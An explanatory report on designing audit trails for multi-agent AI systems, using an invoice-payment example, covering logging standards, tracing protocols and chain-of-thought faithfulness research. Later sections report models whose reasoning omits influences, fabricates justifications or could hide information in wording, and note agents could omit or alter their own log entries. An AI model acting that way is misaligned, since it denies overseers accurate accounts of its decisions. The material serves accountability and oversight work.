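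| Errors, retries, blocked attempts | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Outcome | entry 118 used for the note | transfer accepted, receipt not confirmed |

From this record, an auditor can tell that the intake agent had the current entry in its input but selected the superseded one, which broke the rule that only current entries may be used. The auditor can also see that the company had installed no check that would have stopped it. The record helps the auditor judge the approver fairly, because it shows that the approver's screen displayed an old date but gave no sign that a newer entry existed. Planted faults can test whether an investigator needs every one of these fields.

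Storage is the obvious objection. Sharif estimates 800 to 2,000 bytes for an entry with optional fields, or roughly 10 to 20 megabytes a day for an agent that produces 10,000 entries. Those entries leave out the prompts and results, which can be far larger. One solution is to keep the long texts in a separate store with its own access rules and put only a reference in the entry. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends this for production systems where volume or sensitive data is a concern, although it still listed a common format for the references as future work. This works only if the store keeps each text for as long as the record keeps the reference to it.

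### When one missing field makes a rule undecidable

A fuller log doesn't necessarily let you answer more questions. Nian and colleagues prove this for rules that a machine can check against a record, giving a verdict of kept, broken or undecidable.

If a rule requires a field that can be recovered from the record for none of the steps that could supply evidence about the rule, an auditor can't tell from the record whether the workflow followed it.

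To reach a verdict, the auditor needs every field in *F*, and may collect them from different steps. The union of the sets *R*(*s*) must therefore contain *F*. But *f* is in none of these sets, so it isn't in their union, and the auditor can't reach a verdict. Adding more entries without *f* doesn't change this.

To check the rule that a payment above €10,000 needs approval from someone whose spending limit covers it, an auditor needs to know the amount, the approver and the approver's limit. If the record of the €12,400 payment reads "approval granted, 11:32" and the format has no field for the approver, nobody can tell whether the payment was properly approved. The record would be the same whether the approval came from the finance manager, as the rule allows, or from a clerk with a €5,000 limit, which would break the rule.

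If the record doesn't show who approved an invoice, the company can't check other rules either. For example, it may forbid people to approve invoices from jobs they started themselves, and it may let the deputy approve only after the approver has had two days. Adding one field to the approval entry to record who approved would make all three rules checkable, but logging every tool call in more detail would not.

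The researchers say that the result isn't deep, and it follows almost directly from how they define a decidable rule. It is also a little too strong, because it treats the required fields as the same in every run. A €900 invoice can't break the approval rule, whoever was on duty, so the amount alone settles whether the run complied. If the record is known to be complete and contains no approval for a €12,400 payment, the run broke the rule and the approver's name is irrelevant. The missing field matters in runs where a large payment has an approval of unknown origin, which are the ones an auditor is likely to be asked about.

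A record can contain every required field and still support a wrong verdict if the software filled in one of those fields incorrectly.

One practical way to design the record is to start from the rules. For each rule, the designers list the fields needed to tell whether a run followed it, then check that each field will appear in at least one entry of every run. The approver's name doesn't have to be in the payment entry if the approval entry has it. The check has to happen before rollout because later analysis can't recover a field that every entry omitted and that left no trace in the surviving text.

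### How the current formats compare

A company can take some of its field names from OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, which cover model calls, agents and tools. Many monitoring products already read OpenTelemetry data. The conventions' default settings suit an engineer looking for slow or failing calls better than an auditor. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* also explains that instructions, messages, tool arguments and tool results are all opt-in. The project has sensible reasons for this, including storage costs, privacy law and the need to control access to user data separately from operational data. But a company that keeps the defaults will record only the supplier lookup's tool name, call identifier and duration, and not which supplier entry came back.

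An audit record has to cover every run with consequences. Operators of ordinary telemetry often keep only a sample of traces to save money, and the discarded traces may include the run that went wrong.

The conventions have also been changing quickly. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added details of tool calls, 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol, 1.40 added retrieval and 1.41 added whole workflows. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice on the old page, confirms that the project no longer maintains them there. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that on 21 August the new repository had no official release and still labelled the conventions "Development", meaning not yet stable.

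Older instrumentation keeps using the older field names by default, so two agents in one pipeline may record the same fact under different names. Each entry should therefore state which version of the conventions it follows.

OpenInference is a similar set of conventions from Arize AI, an AI monitoring company. It is an open-source project built on OpenTelemetry, not a formal standard. It records inputs and outputs unless a developer hides them, which makes its defaults more useful to an auditor but riskier for privacy. It can also convert its records to OpenTelemetry's names. Arize AI's *GenAI Conformance* describes how to test the converted records by running the instrumentation against mock model services and using a checker to list which OpenTelemetry fields are present and which are missing. A company could run a similar test on its own pipeline, since a product that claims to support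 a format may still leave fields empty.

PROV is a general standard for describing where things come from, adopted by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 2013. It has three kinds of node: entities such as documents, activities such as a lookup, and agents, who may be people, organisations or programs. Links between them record, for instance, that an activity used an entity or that one entity derives from another. PROV-AGENT, which Souza and colleagues proposed in 2025, extends this to AI agents, their tools, prompts and model calls. Wang and colleagues list it as peer-reviewed in their survey, but it is a research model that no standards body has adopted. PROV is the most natural of these formats for dependency edges, because it can record that the payment used the note and that the note derives from register entry 118. However, it doesn't prescribe what a company must record, so a valid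 PROV record could omit the approver.

Sharif's Agent Audit Trail is the only one of these formats designed specifically as an audit record for AI agents. It requires twelve fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome and a fingerprint of the previous entry that exposes later edits. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text does. To protect privacy, the format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the record and requires fingerprints of tool arguments and results instead.

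This is a serious limitation for the invoice, because the auditor can't read the account number from the record. If both register entries still exist and the auditor knows the other arguments and their exact layout, they can compute the fingerprint for each account and see which one matches. This doesn't work if someone has deleted the outdated entry. The format allows a company to keep the raw data in a separate system linked to the record, and an investigation would then depend on that system.

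The format also handles approvals poorly. When an agent escalates a decision, the entry must identify who received the request, but no mandatory field identifies who answered it. An optional field covers people who intervene in or override an agent's action, but it's unclear whether simply approving the agent's proposal counts as either. In the draft's example, a £500 transfer, the agent makes the "approve" decision itself. The entry records a confidence of 0.97 and that the agent considered two alternatives, but not what they were.

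The comparison below uses OpenTelemetry's text from before the move:

| Field | OpenTelemetry | OpenInference | PROV with PROV-AGENT | Sharif's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | both, where available | agent's name | agent as a node, version as an added detail | both mandatory |
| Model | model requested and model that responded | model's name | model linked to each call | optional |
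| Inputs to the model | opt-in | yes, unless hidden | prompt as an entity | optional fingerprint |
| Options and selection | no dedicated field | no dedicated field | possible, if the company models it | type of decision, optional number of alternatives |
| Tool arguments and results | opt-in | yes, unless hidden | data used and generated | fingerprints only |
| Origin of data | retrieval steps | retrieved documents | yes, as links | link to the previous entry only |
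| Rule checks | no dedicated field for tool calls | a step type for guardrails | possible, if the company models it | optional rule name and reasons for denial |
| Approval and what the approver saw | no dedicated field for tool calls | no dedicated field | possible, if the company models it | recipient of the request, optional fingerprint of the context |
| Errors | type of error | error details | possible, if the company models it | outcome mandatory, separate error entries |
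| Status | in development, no release by 21 August 2026 | open-source project | PROV a W3C standard, PROV-AGENT a research model | individual draft |

Sharif's draft is a proposal, so a vendor's claim to comply with it is not a claim to comply with an adopted standard. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft gives "Standards Track" as its intended status, but that is only Sharif's intention, and the IETF's page for the first version, from March 2026, classed it as an individual document with no place in the publication process. The second version, dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

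The invoice pipeline could reasonably use OpenTelemetry's names with content capture switched on, PROV's links for the origin of data, and the draft's practice of writing an entry before each payment. The company would still have to add its own fields for the options, the selection and the approval screen.

### Where to capture the record

The point in the system where an entry is recorded limits what it can contain. An agent's own code can log the options the agent had and the reasons it gave. But the agent could then omit or alter entries about its own actions without anyone outside noticing. Sharif's draft accepts self-recording only for agents whose identity no outside authority has confirmed. For all others, it recommends that a separate component write the entries and sign them with its own key.

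The framework that runs the agent is the best place to capture the full prompt and the model's reply, which together record the selection between the two supplier entries. Its automatic logging may miss tools that the company's own code calls directly. OpenTelemetry advises developers to add logging for those calls by hand. Coverage can also shrink as the framework changes, because maintainers have to keep adapting the logging to it.

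A tool gateway sits between an agent and its tools and intercepts the calls that pass through it. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a gateway that members of their own group built and that works with 14 agent frameworks. For each call, it records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and whether it allowed the call, blocked it or held it for a person. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was under about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Independent tests would be more convincing, especially on attacks, but the delay seems too small to be an argument against gateways.

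In the invoice run, a gateway would record that the lookup returned entries 118 and 342 and that the payment went to the account from entry 118. It wouldn't record the agent's choice of entry 118, because the agent made it between the two calls. The auditor could infer the choice from the account number here, but couldn't if both entries had listed the same account with different payment terms. A gateway also misses anything that doesn't pass through it, such as a command that reads a file directly.

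The target system, here the register or the payment service, can record what took effect, whichever route the request took. It usually has little information about the cause. If all four agents log in to the register with the same account, its log doesn't show which one acted, and the bank has no record of the prompt or the approval screen.

Even a large vendor's audit log can be missing entries. In August 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read and summarise a company's files, could summarise a file without leaving an entry for it in the audit log if the user asked for the summary without a link to the file. Microsoft fixed the fault, but a customer searching the earlier logs for everyone who had read a confidential file could have got an incomplete list with no sign that anything was missing.

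The best protection is to compare records from two places. Each transfer on the bank statement should have an entry at the gateway, and each read in the register's log should match a lookup in the framework's trace. Before rollout, a tester can also have the agent read a marked test file and check that the entry appears. These checks find actions missing from the record, but they don't show whether the reason for an action is missing. Aegis, for example, records which agent made a call and in which session, but not the full chain of delegation behind it, so its entry for the €12,400 payment might not lead back to the clerk who started the job.

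## Tracing responsibility across handoffs

The entry for the €12,400 payment leads back to the clerk only if every handoff between them passes on the connecting information. The record needs a trace identifier shared by all steps of the run, a link from each entry to its parent (the entry that triggered it), and the identity of whoever acted. It must also state the authority behind each step, including who granted it, who received it and its limits.

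Suppose accounts clerk 2 starts a batch of new invoices, and the software opens run 2291 for this one. The connected entries could look like this:

| Entry | Actor and step | Parent | Authority for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | accounts clerk 2 starts the batch | none | the clerk's own role |
| 1 to 4 | intake agent reads the invoice, looks up the supplier, selects an entry and writes note 77 | the entry before | from the clerk: read invoices and the register, write one note per invoice |
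| 5 | matching agent checks the purchase order | 4 | from the clerk: read the order and the note, change neither |
| 6 | routing agent sends the invoice to the approver | 5 | from the clerk: choose the route by amount |
| 7 | finance approver 1 approves | 6 | the approver's own limit of €25,000 |
| 8 | payment agent pays | 7 | from the approver: pay invoice 5530 once, €12,400, to the account ending 7741 |

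An auditor can follow the parent links from entry 8 back through the approver and the three earlier agents to the clerk. Unlike the parent links, the last column shows that the authority to pay came from the approver, since the clerk is allowed to start batches but not to approve payments.

### When one agent drops the identifier

Now suppose the matching agent passes on the invoice and the match result but drops the trace identifier. The routing agent's tracing software receives no identifier, so it starts a new trace. The company then has two traces that both look complete. One begins with the clerk and ends with a successful match, and the other begins with the routing agent and ends with a payment. An auditor who starts from the payment can trace it back only to the routing agent.

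The invoice number may be enough to join the two traces, if both contain it and only one clerk's batch included the invoice.

The original mistake may still be traceable even though the link to the clerk is gone. Entry 8 shows that the payment agent read version 1 of note 77, and entry 4 shows that the intake agent wrote it, so this dependency edge leads to the wrong supplier entry. Conversely, an unbroken trace without any record of memory would lead to the clerk but not to the source of the account number.

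Traces often break during long waits. The invoice may sit in a queue for two days before the approver responds. Amazon Web Services advises developers to put a separate correlation identifier in each queued message, so that the records can still be linked if the receiving side starts a new trace.

The harness should attach all these identifiers, because a model that has to copy them into its messages may leave them out. Before rollout, a tester can also search for traces that don't begin with a person or a scheduled job, since those are probably missing their beginning.

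### Who was permitted to act and who caused the outcome

A log can record that the approver authorised a payment even if nobody can verify the authorisation. Delegation credentials are meant to make it verifiable. Current proposals build on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user with limited rights and without the user's password. A server issues a signed token, which the receiving service checks before it acts.

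*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives an example of such a token for a calendar agent. It names the server that issued it, the agent, the one service that may accept it, the permitted action and the expiry time. It also contains the trace identifier, the parent event and the chain of delegation from the user to the agent. When an agent passes on part of its job, it gives the next agent narrower rights, and another name is added to the chain. The IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* likewise proposes using OAuth and related standards for agents. An IETF working group has since adopted that draft under a new name.

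In the invoice run, the payment agent's token would permit one payment of €12,400 to the account ending 7741. The token would be valid, and the payment service would correctly accept it. The credentials would prove that the payment was permitted, but they wouldn't reveal the mistake. Nian and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that research on authenticated delegation, such as the work of South and colleagues in 2025, addresses who is permitted to act, while tracing who caused an outcome across several agents remains a largely open problem.

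An auditor can look for causes by asking, for each step, whether the money would still have gone to the old account if that step had gone differently. It would not have gone there if the intake agent had selected entry 342, if the maintainer had removed entry 118, or if the approver had noticed the old date and refused. Without the clerk's batch there would have been no payment at all, so this test also counts the clerk as a cause. To decide which of these contributions was a fault, the auditor needs the rules and owners from the workflow map.

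### Why some outcomes need a graph

The faulty payment required an account number and an approval, which reached the payment agent by different paths. The account number came through note 77, and the approval came through matching, routing and the approver, who had also seen the account number. A single chain has to leave something out, and the parent links in the table above omit the register maintainer, who took no part in the run.

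A chain helps even less when no single step was wrong. Suppose two clerks' batches each contain a €6,000 invoice from the same supplier, each for half of the same order. Both invoices are below the €10,000 approval threshold, so the routing agent sends them straight to payment, and the company pays €12,000 without approval. Each payment has a complete chain in which every agent followed its rules. The auditor can see the problem only by linking the two chains through the supplier.

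Nian and colleagues say that for joint outcomes like this, the auditor has to recover part of the interaction graph instead of a chain. Nobody can draw that graph in advance if agents create other agents during a run. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* describes ReDel, a system that records the relationships between agents as they form.

A graph of influences can grow to include everyone who ever edited a prompt or a register entry, and it doesn't show how to divide responsibility among them. It is most useful for checking that the auditor hasn't overlooked a contributor.

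### What the Model Context Protocol carries

Much of this information has to travel through shared protocols, which were not designed as audit systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which many agents reach their tools, has explicitly supported tracing since its 28 July 2026 version. Its *Overview* (2026) reserves three optional fields in each request for trace context, the information that connects one program's trace to the next. The most important is `traceparent`, which holds a format version, the trace identifier, the identifier of the calling span, and a flag showing whether the caller may have recorded the trace.

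These fields must have the same names everywhere. A developer who renamed `traceparent` would break the trace, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change. With fixed names, one trace can follow a tool call from the original application through the MCP server to whatever that server calls next (Model Context Protocol release post, 2026).

Another reserved field, `baggage`, can carry additional values. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for agents on the Kubernetes computing platform, proposes using it to carry the ID of the user who delegated authority. This would help connect the payment to a person, but the value is plain text, so it doesn't prove that the user delegated authority.

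In September 2026, Duraphe criticised MCP in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* for lacking built-in standards for tracing and logging. The criticism is too strong on tracing, because the July version includes an optional field for it, although auditors can't count on that field being filled in. The criticism is fairer on logging, because the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecates the protocol's own logging feature and points developers to OpenTelemetry as one replacement.

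The July version also removed the session identifier, so a server can no longer use it to group an agent's calls. If a connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client has to resend the call under a new request identifier. The payment tool's log would then contain two requests, and the auditor would need the trace identifier or the invoice number to see that both concern the same payment.

MCP requests can include the name of the program that sent them, but the sender fills in this field and the protocol doesn't verify it. The specification advises against relying on the name for security decisions.

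### What the Agent2Agent protocol carries

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents pass tasks to one another, including agents from different vendors. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026. That version still appears to be current, since MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) list it as the supported version for a 2 November release.

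Under the A2A specification, the receiving agent creates an identifier for each task. An optional context identifier groups related tasks, and a message can refer to earlier tasks. These fields connect the exchanges between two agents, but not necessarily to the rest of the run, because the receiving agent may pass work to a third agent under new identifiers.

A2A deliberately treats agents as opaque. The calling agent receives results but doesn't need to see the other agent's tools, memory or plans. Even the task history can be incomplete, because the receiving agent decides which messages to keep. If a company replaced its matching agent with an outside one, the company would receive "match" or "mismatch" and might never learn whether the outside agent had looked at the note.

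A2A messages don't identify the user or the calling agent either. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* relies on credentials in the web request's headers for identity, and recommends sending trace context in the headers too. The agent framework AG2 does put trace context in a header, according to its documentation page *Tracing Remote Agents*, but the monitoring company Splunk puts it in the metadata of the A2A message. If one agent writes trace context to the header and the next reads only the metadata, the trace breaks, even though both products support tracing.

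Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional traceability extension that could make opaque agents easier to audit. An agent using it returns a list of the tools and agents it called, with those agents' traces nested inside its own. Both sides have to support the extension, and the list is still the agent's own account of what it did.

| What an auditor needs | MCP, July 2026 | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
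| Link to the rest of the run | optional trace context in the request | task and context identifiers, trace context recommended in web headers |
| Identity of the caller | optional, unverified name; credentials over web connections | credentials in web headers |
| Person who started the task | no dedicated field | no dedicated field |
| Limits of the delegation | credentials only | credentials only |
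| What the receiver did internally | not included | only with an extension |

A company that uses either protocol therefore has to record the delegation itself and keep enough of the credentials' contents to show later what they permitted. It should not store the tokens in usable form, because anyone who read the log could then try to use them.

### When agents cross organisational boundaries

Inside one company, an administrator can make every agent use the same identifiers. When work passes to another organisation, each party holds only part of the evidence. In the invoice case, the company has the clerk's instruction, the supplier lookup and the approval. The bank knows who owned the old account and whether the transfer went through. The supplier knows when it changed accounts and whether it told anyone. If the supplier says it sent a notice in March and the company has no trace of one,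 the company's record alone can't show whether the notice was sent.

Reid and colleagues argue in a report for the Australian government that a company loses controls as its agents move beyond its systems. In an environment shared with other organisations, the company can no longer change every agent, and conflicting incentives create new ways to fail. On the open internet, nobody may be able to act. They advise companies to work out before deployment where their control ends, and add that the controls depend on missing infrastructure, including standards for agent identity.

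Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a technical structure for this problem in their Agent Auditing Architecture. The first version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, appeared in May 2026 and a second in September. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault or whom to ask for a refund.

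In Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, every party records its own part, and a shared audit context travels with each request. The context contains a trace identifier, a reference to the preceding event, the current actor and the person or organisation it acts for. They note that ordinary trace context could serve as a basis but would need extra information on identity, delegation and authorisation.

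The draft has four types of record, which would apply to the invoice as follows:

- **Interaction records** hold instructions, approvals and conversations, such as the clerk's request for the batch.
- **Action records** describe an action at the point where it took effect. The payment service would write one for the transfer, based on the request it received and not on the payment agent's account of it.
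- **Delegation records** state who gave authority to whom, for what and with which limits.
- **Authorisation transition records** show changes in permission. Before entry 7, the payment agent could not pay invoice 5530, and afterwards it could.

The last type improves on a list of permissions because an auditor can replay the changes in order and see what each agent was allowed to do at 11:40. The design handles joint outcomes less well. In the draft's examples, each record refers to a single parent, so the payment could point to the approval or to the note with the account number, but not both. PROV's links between data and its sources could fill this gap.

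Separate records also let the parties check one another. If the company and the bank both record a payment of €12,400 but list different accounts, the auditor knows where to look. According to the draft, its approach can't help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

Sharing the context can also reveal to outsiders that a workflow exists, roughly how large it is and who took part earlier. For example, a supplier might learn which of the company's approvers handles its invoices. The draft suggests replacing the chain of names at the boundary with an identifier that only the originating company can translate. Investigators at the bank would then need the company's help to identify anyone, even if the company itself is under investigation.

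All this is still a proposal. The draft is an individual submission to the IETF, and its field names are placeholders. But the IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* lists a working group on the subject as forming. A company that starts now has to rely on contracts. It could agree with the bank on an identifier that accompanies every payment, how long both sides keep records, and who answers questions in a dispute. Before rollout, it could make a test transfer, give the bank only the identifier, and ask it to find the transfer.

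### Recovering the author when the logs are gone

Sometimes the only evidence left is a piece of text, such as a report copied into an email. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose a way to recover which agent wrote which part. Their method, implicit execution tracing, hides a statistical signal in each agent's wording as the model generates it.

A language model scores every possible next token and then picks one, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. Each agent has a secret key. For each token, the software shuffles the vocabulary in an order that depends on the key and the preceding words, shifts the scores slightly in a pattern specific to that agent, and reverses the shuffle. The agent then uses certain words slightly more often than it otherwise would. A reader shouldn't notice the difference, but someone with the key can measure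 it.

The auditor holds a registry of all the agents' keys. For each token *j* and each agent *a*, the auditor computes a value *xⱼ*(*a*) that measures how well the token fits that agent's pattern. Single tokens reveal little, so the auditor averages over a window of *w* tokens:

*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) · (*xₜ*(*a*) + … + *xₜ₊w₋₁*(*a*))

The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that stretch. To find where one agent's text ends and another's begins, the method looks for a lasting change in the gap between the top two agents.

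The researchers tested the method on dialogues between agents arranged in a star, a chain or a tree, and report that it attributed passages accurately without harming the quality of the text. They also tested it on transcripts of failed runs after removing the agents' names or scrambling the boundaries between messages, and report that it could still recover who wrote what. They then use the reconstructed transcript for a separate task, naming the agent responsible for the failure, which requires finding the cause of the failure as well as the author of a passage.

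The method can't replace logging. It works only if every agent embeds its signal honestly when it writes, so the company has to install it in advance, as it would a log. The company also needs control over how the model picks its tokens, which it may not have if it rents the model from a provider. Finally, the method needs enough free text to carry a signal, and a payment instruction consists mostly of an amount and an account number, which the agent can't vary.

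Even a perfect result would identify only the author of the words. It wouldn't show which supplier entries the intake agent saw, which tool it called or who authorised the payment. If the matching agent restated the wrong account number in its summary, the signal would correctly identify the matching agent as the author, even though the intake agent had made the mistake.

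## Whether an agent's stated reasons explain its decisions

An auditor who has established that the intake agent selected entry 118 will want to know why. Many audit templates include the agent's rationale, as the FINOS draft control does. "Rationale" can mean the option the agent selected, the reasoning text it wrote before acting, or an explanation it gave afterwards, and each is evidence of something different.

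The record lists entry 118 as the agent's selection, and the account number in the payment confirms it, but neither shows why the agent chose that entry.

Many models write reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. If the harness stored the text at the time, it proves that the model wrote it before acting. It can also show what the agent had noticed. For example, if the text discusses both supplier entries, the agent didn't overlook entry 342. But the reasoning text doesn't prove that the reasons it gives determined the choice, or that nothing else did.

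An explanation written after a decision doesn't prove why the agent made it. The model generates the explanation as new text, using whatever part of the record it receives. A different model with the same record could write an equally plausible explanation. Such explanations are still useful for suggesting possible causes to test.

An agent's decision should have its own field in the audit trail, because software that infers the decision from prose often gets it wrong. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), agents playing poker reasoned, stated a decision and then made a move. When a simple text search extracted the decision from the prose, Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to contradict itself in 26.4% of cases, largely because the search picked up options the agent had only considered. When the agent had to put its decision on a labelled line, the rate was 0.7%.

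However, the decision didn't always follow from the reasoning. Wang also made the agents write down their inputs and the rule they were applying. In a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, the inputs were plausible and the rule was right, but the decision contradicted them. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, the share was 8%. An intake agent could write that only current entries are allowed, note that entry 118 is superseded, and select it anyway. An auditor can spot that contradiction by reading the text, but can't tell what caused it.

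### Experiments with hints

To test whether reasoning text reflects what drove a model's answer, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced that answer. They usually ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they count the hint as an influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint.

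Chen, Benton and colleagues used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of influenced answers and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, and 41,832 runs produced 10,276 influenced answers. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% by model and also depended on the hint. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, but acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer before in only 35.5%.

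These rates don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double the earlier figure, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rates also depend on the judging method. The average over all models was 69.7% with one automated judge and 82.6% with another method. Young also ran each question only once per condition. If a model's answers vary between runs, it may give the hinted answer by chance, and then there is no influence from the hint for its reasoning to mention.

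Young's comparison of reasoning with final answers is more useful to an auditor. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. A company that keeps only the agent's final message may lose most mentions of the hint.

Agents often get the decisive information from a tool, as the intake agent did from the register. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether that makes a difference. They asked 15 open-weight models about contested questions and supplied evidence of the user's own views, either in the user's message or, in identical words, in a tool result. They then measured how often an answer followed those views although the reasoning recorded no decision to do so:

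*u* = *f* (1 − *v*)

Here *f* is the share of answers that follow the user's views, and *v* is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision. If half the answers follow the user's views and the reasoning states this in 60% of them, *u* is 0.2. On all 15 models, *u* was 0.03 to 0.21 higher for tool results.

Instructing the models to attribute every piece of information to its source narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about what they took from the user's message. The test used opinions rather than supplier records, and it measured what the models' reasoning reported, not what caused their answers. Still, a company shouldn't expect to solve the problem by telling the intake agent to name its sources.

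The 2026 evidence on the leading commercial models is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, mostly because it is shorter and sometimes empty. In two test settings, the problem remained even when the reasoning was long. A planted change shifted the model's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares the three leading developers' disclosures. Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models but still legible, and Anthropic's internal tests find unfaithful reasoning in all its models but less in the more powerful ones. None of the three developers publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.

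Hints mainly expose reasons made up to fit an answer, so a full set of tests would need more than hints. Davies and Bearman describe two other failures. The model may need its written reasoning to work out the answer even though the words don't describe the calculation, or it may hide information in its choice of words. Testers look for these failures by altering or paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether the model's performance drops as expected.

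### When the provider withholds the reasoning

A company may not be able to obtain the reasoning at all. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed providers' interfaces in May 2026, OpenAI's reasoning models return a summary and a count of the hidden tokens. Anthropic's may return the full text, a summary or nothing, and some return nothing by default. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) points out that a customer's monitor can read only a summary of the Claude 4.5 models' reasoning.

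A model writes these summaries, so they can leave out the sentence an auditor needs. They can also be missing altogether, as up to 80% were on long simulated cyberattacks when the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra. The company should therefore label the audit record as holding full reasoning, a summary or neither. If it holds neither, the company should also note, if it can tell, whether the agent produced no reasoning or the provider withheld it.

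### Testing a reason by replay

Reading a trace can show that an agent's stated reason is consistent with its decision, but showing that the reason affected the decision requires an intervention. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes this distinction for models that act in the physical world. For an agent, the tester replays the step with one input changed and checks whether the decision changes. The tester can do this only if the company has stored everything the agent received.

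Suppose the intake agent wrote that it chose entry 118 because the name matched the invoice exactly. Entry 118 has the supplier's full name, entry 342 has a shortened one, and the lookup listed entry 118 first. The tester replays the selection 20 times with the original input, then 20 times with each of three changes. The results could look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Input to the intake agent | Selected 118 | Selected 342 |
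|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14 | 6 |
| Entry 118 replaced by an unrelated supplier's entry | 0 | 20 |
| Name in entry 118 shortened to match entry 342 | 13 | 7 |
| Entry 342 listed first | 3 | 17 |

Replacing the outdated entry removed the error, so the register contributed to the wrong payment. But this doesn't explain why the agent preferred entry 118 when it had both entries. Changing the order of the entries made a large difference, and changing the name made almost none. The agent seems to favour whichever entry comes first, so its stated reason is probably not the main cause of its choice.

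The repetitions are essential because the agent doesn't always make the same choice. With the original input, it selects entry 342 in 30% of replays. A tester who changed something irrelevant and replayed the step only once would have a 30% chance of seeing a different selection and wrongly concluding that the change had caused it. Runs may differ even with random sampling switched off.

The effect of a change is *d* = *p*₀ − *p*₁, where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shares of replays that select entry 118 before and after it. With *n* independent replays of each version, an approximate 95% interval is

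*d* ± 1.96 √[(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) / *n*]

This gives an effect of 0.55 for the order of the entries, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.80. For the name, the effect is 0.05, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.34, so the name could still matter quite a lot. With 200 replays of each version instead of 20, and the same shares, the margin for the name would shrink to about 0.09.

Sometimes either of two causes is enough to produce a decision. A different agent might select entry 118 if it either comes first or has the full name. When both are true, changing only the order or only the name has no effect, because the other is enough. A tester who tried one change at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters, because only changing both together reveals their effect. Testing every combination of *k* suspected causes takes 2ᵏ versions of the input, so it is practical only for a short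 list.

The same thing can happen between sources. If the intake agent could also read last month's note with the old account number, removing entry 118 from the register might not stop the wrong payment, so the tester would have to remove both the entry and the note.

The agent has to write its reasoning afresh during each replay, because its decision can follow the old reasoning even when the history has changed. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave two small open-weight models a set of files, some locked, and told them never to move a locked one. They then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Across 114 pairs, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it had the reasoning written for the locked version, but moved it in 43 when given the reasoning written for the unlocked version. When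 the reasoning stayed fixed, changing the history altered the decision to move the file in at most two pairs. A tester who replaced the supplier entry but kept the old reasoning could therefore find no effect, even if the entry had determined the original choice.

Deleting the stated reason from the reasoning text isn't a good test either. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the sentences that said whether the file was locked, the decision changed in just one pair. The action appeared to follow the text's overall conclusions and plan. The other model, Qwen3.5-9B, responded much less to swapped reasoning when a file's lock had changed during the run, so how strongly the reasoning affects the decision has to be measured for each model and task.

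Even a careful replay shows what the agent tends to do with a given input, which may not explain what it did in the original run. The practical gain can also be modest. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let an automated investigator rerun failed agent systems from a suspected step and try what-if changes. The investigator identified the step responsible in 33.3% of cases, up from 30.3% with the complete traces alone. Replay seems better suited to checking a suspected cause than to finding one.

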